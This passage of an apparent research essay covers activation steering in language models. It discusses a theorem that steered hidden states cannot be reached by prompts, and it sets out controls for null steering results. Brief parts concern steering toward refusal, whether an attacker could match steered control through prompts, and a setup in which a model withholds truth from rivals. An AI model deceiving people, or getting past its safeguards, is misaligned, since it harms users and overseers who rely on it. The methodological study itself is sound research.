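Another possibility is that steering fails because it creates hidden states that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always creates such states. A model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, so only a finite number of hidden states can occur without steering. Steering moves the model from one of these states, r, to another, r′, only if the steering vector is exactly r′ − r. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, has zero probability of matching any of these differences.

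The argument is harder for a mean difference, because the model's parameters Θ determine both the vector and the states. The proof defines

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

which is zero only if the steered state equals the state from another prompt. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, the parameter settings at which it is zero have a total probability of zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one setting of the parameters at which g isn't zero, and they construct one.

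The theorem also requires the model's activation functions to be real-analytic. GELU is, but ReLU is not, because it has a sharp corner at zero. Training must have started from parameters drawn from a continuous distribution and taken a finite number of steps. The prompts used to compute the vector must be fixed in advance, with at least two in each class. With only one in each, v would be r₊ − r₋, and adding it to r₋ would give exactly r₊. Another theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to force such a match at one token, the states almost surely differ again at the next. The proofs treat hidden states as real numbers, although computers store them with limited precision.

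None of this implies that steering should fail. Adding random noise a billionth as long as the hidden state would also produce a point that no prompt reaches, yet the output would hardly change. The theorem also applies to vectors that make a model refuse, and Mishra and colleagues emphasise that steering can change behaviour strongly. They mainly conclude that controlling a model through its hidden states doesn't prove that an attacker could do the same through prompts.

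The theorem is also about hidden states, not text. A steered model and an unsteered model given a different prompt might both write "I can't help with that". The paper sometimes says that no prompt can produce the steered behaviour itself, which goes further than the theorem supports.

A more plausible explanation is that steering fails when it moves a state so far from any natural one that the later layers may malfunction. When Jisun pushed Gemma towards understanding by eight standard deviations, the text became so repetitive that only 13 percent of its tokens were distinct. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three models, but even the closest prompts produced states far from the steered ones. To test whether distance explains the failures, a researcher would need to check whether vectors that fail move states further from natural ones than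 vectors that work.

### What a null result needs

A positive control should produce a known effect with the same code and, ideally, at a similar layer and strength. Liu steered the model towards refusal on 50 borderline prompts, which raised the number refused from 4 to at most 9. This confirms that the code can change behaviour, but the control used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of 2 to 6, while the main medical tests used layers around 16 and strengths of 0.5 to 3.

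An experiment that deletes a direction needs a control showing that the information is gone. Jayabahu deleted the truth direction and the model's behaviour didn't change, but a new probe still recovered the truth bit perfectly from what remained. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model uses that bit.

Comparing a direction with random ones shows how much of its effect would come from any disturbance to the model. The random pushes must match the tested push in size, but the meaning of "size" depends on the experiment. Jisun first scaled each push to the spread of the states along its direction, which made the random pushes shorter than the tested one. A second comparison used 12 random directions of equal length, and Qwen's warmth increased more with the tested direction than with any of them. With 12 directions the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077, so reaching 0.05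 takes at least 19. For deletion, matching length isn't enough, because a typical random direction contains only about 1/4,096 of a state's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A stricter test of Liu's result would delete other directions along which the states vary as much as they do along the original one.

Researchers also need a dose-response curve, made by pushing in both directions at strengths ranging from too weak to have a visible effect to strong enough to damage the text. The behaviour must have room to change both ways. A model that never tells rivals the truth can't become less truthful, so half of its curve is uninformative. Testing a single strength can be misleading. In the instructed Gemma model, on trials where the bit was 1, truthful answers rose from 42 percent without steering to 52 percent at a push of 0.69 times the median length of a hidden state.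 At twice that strength the figure was 43 percent, so an experiment with only the strongest push would have found almost no effect.
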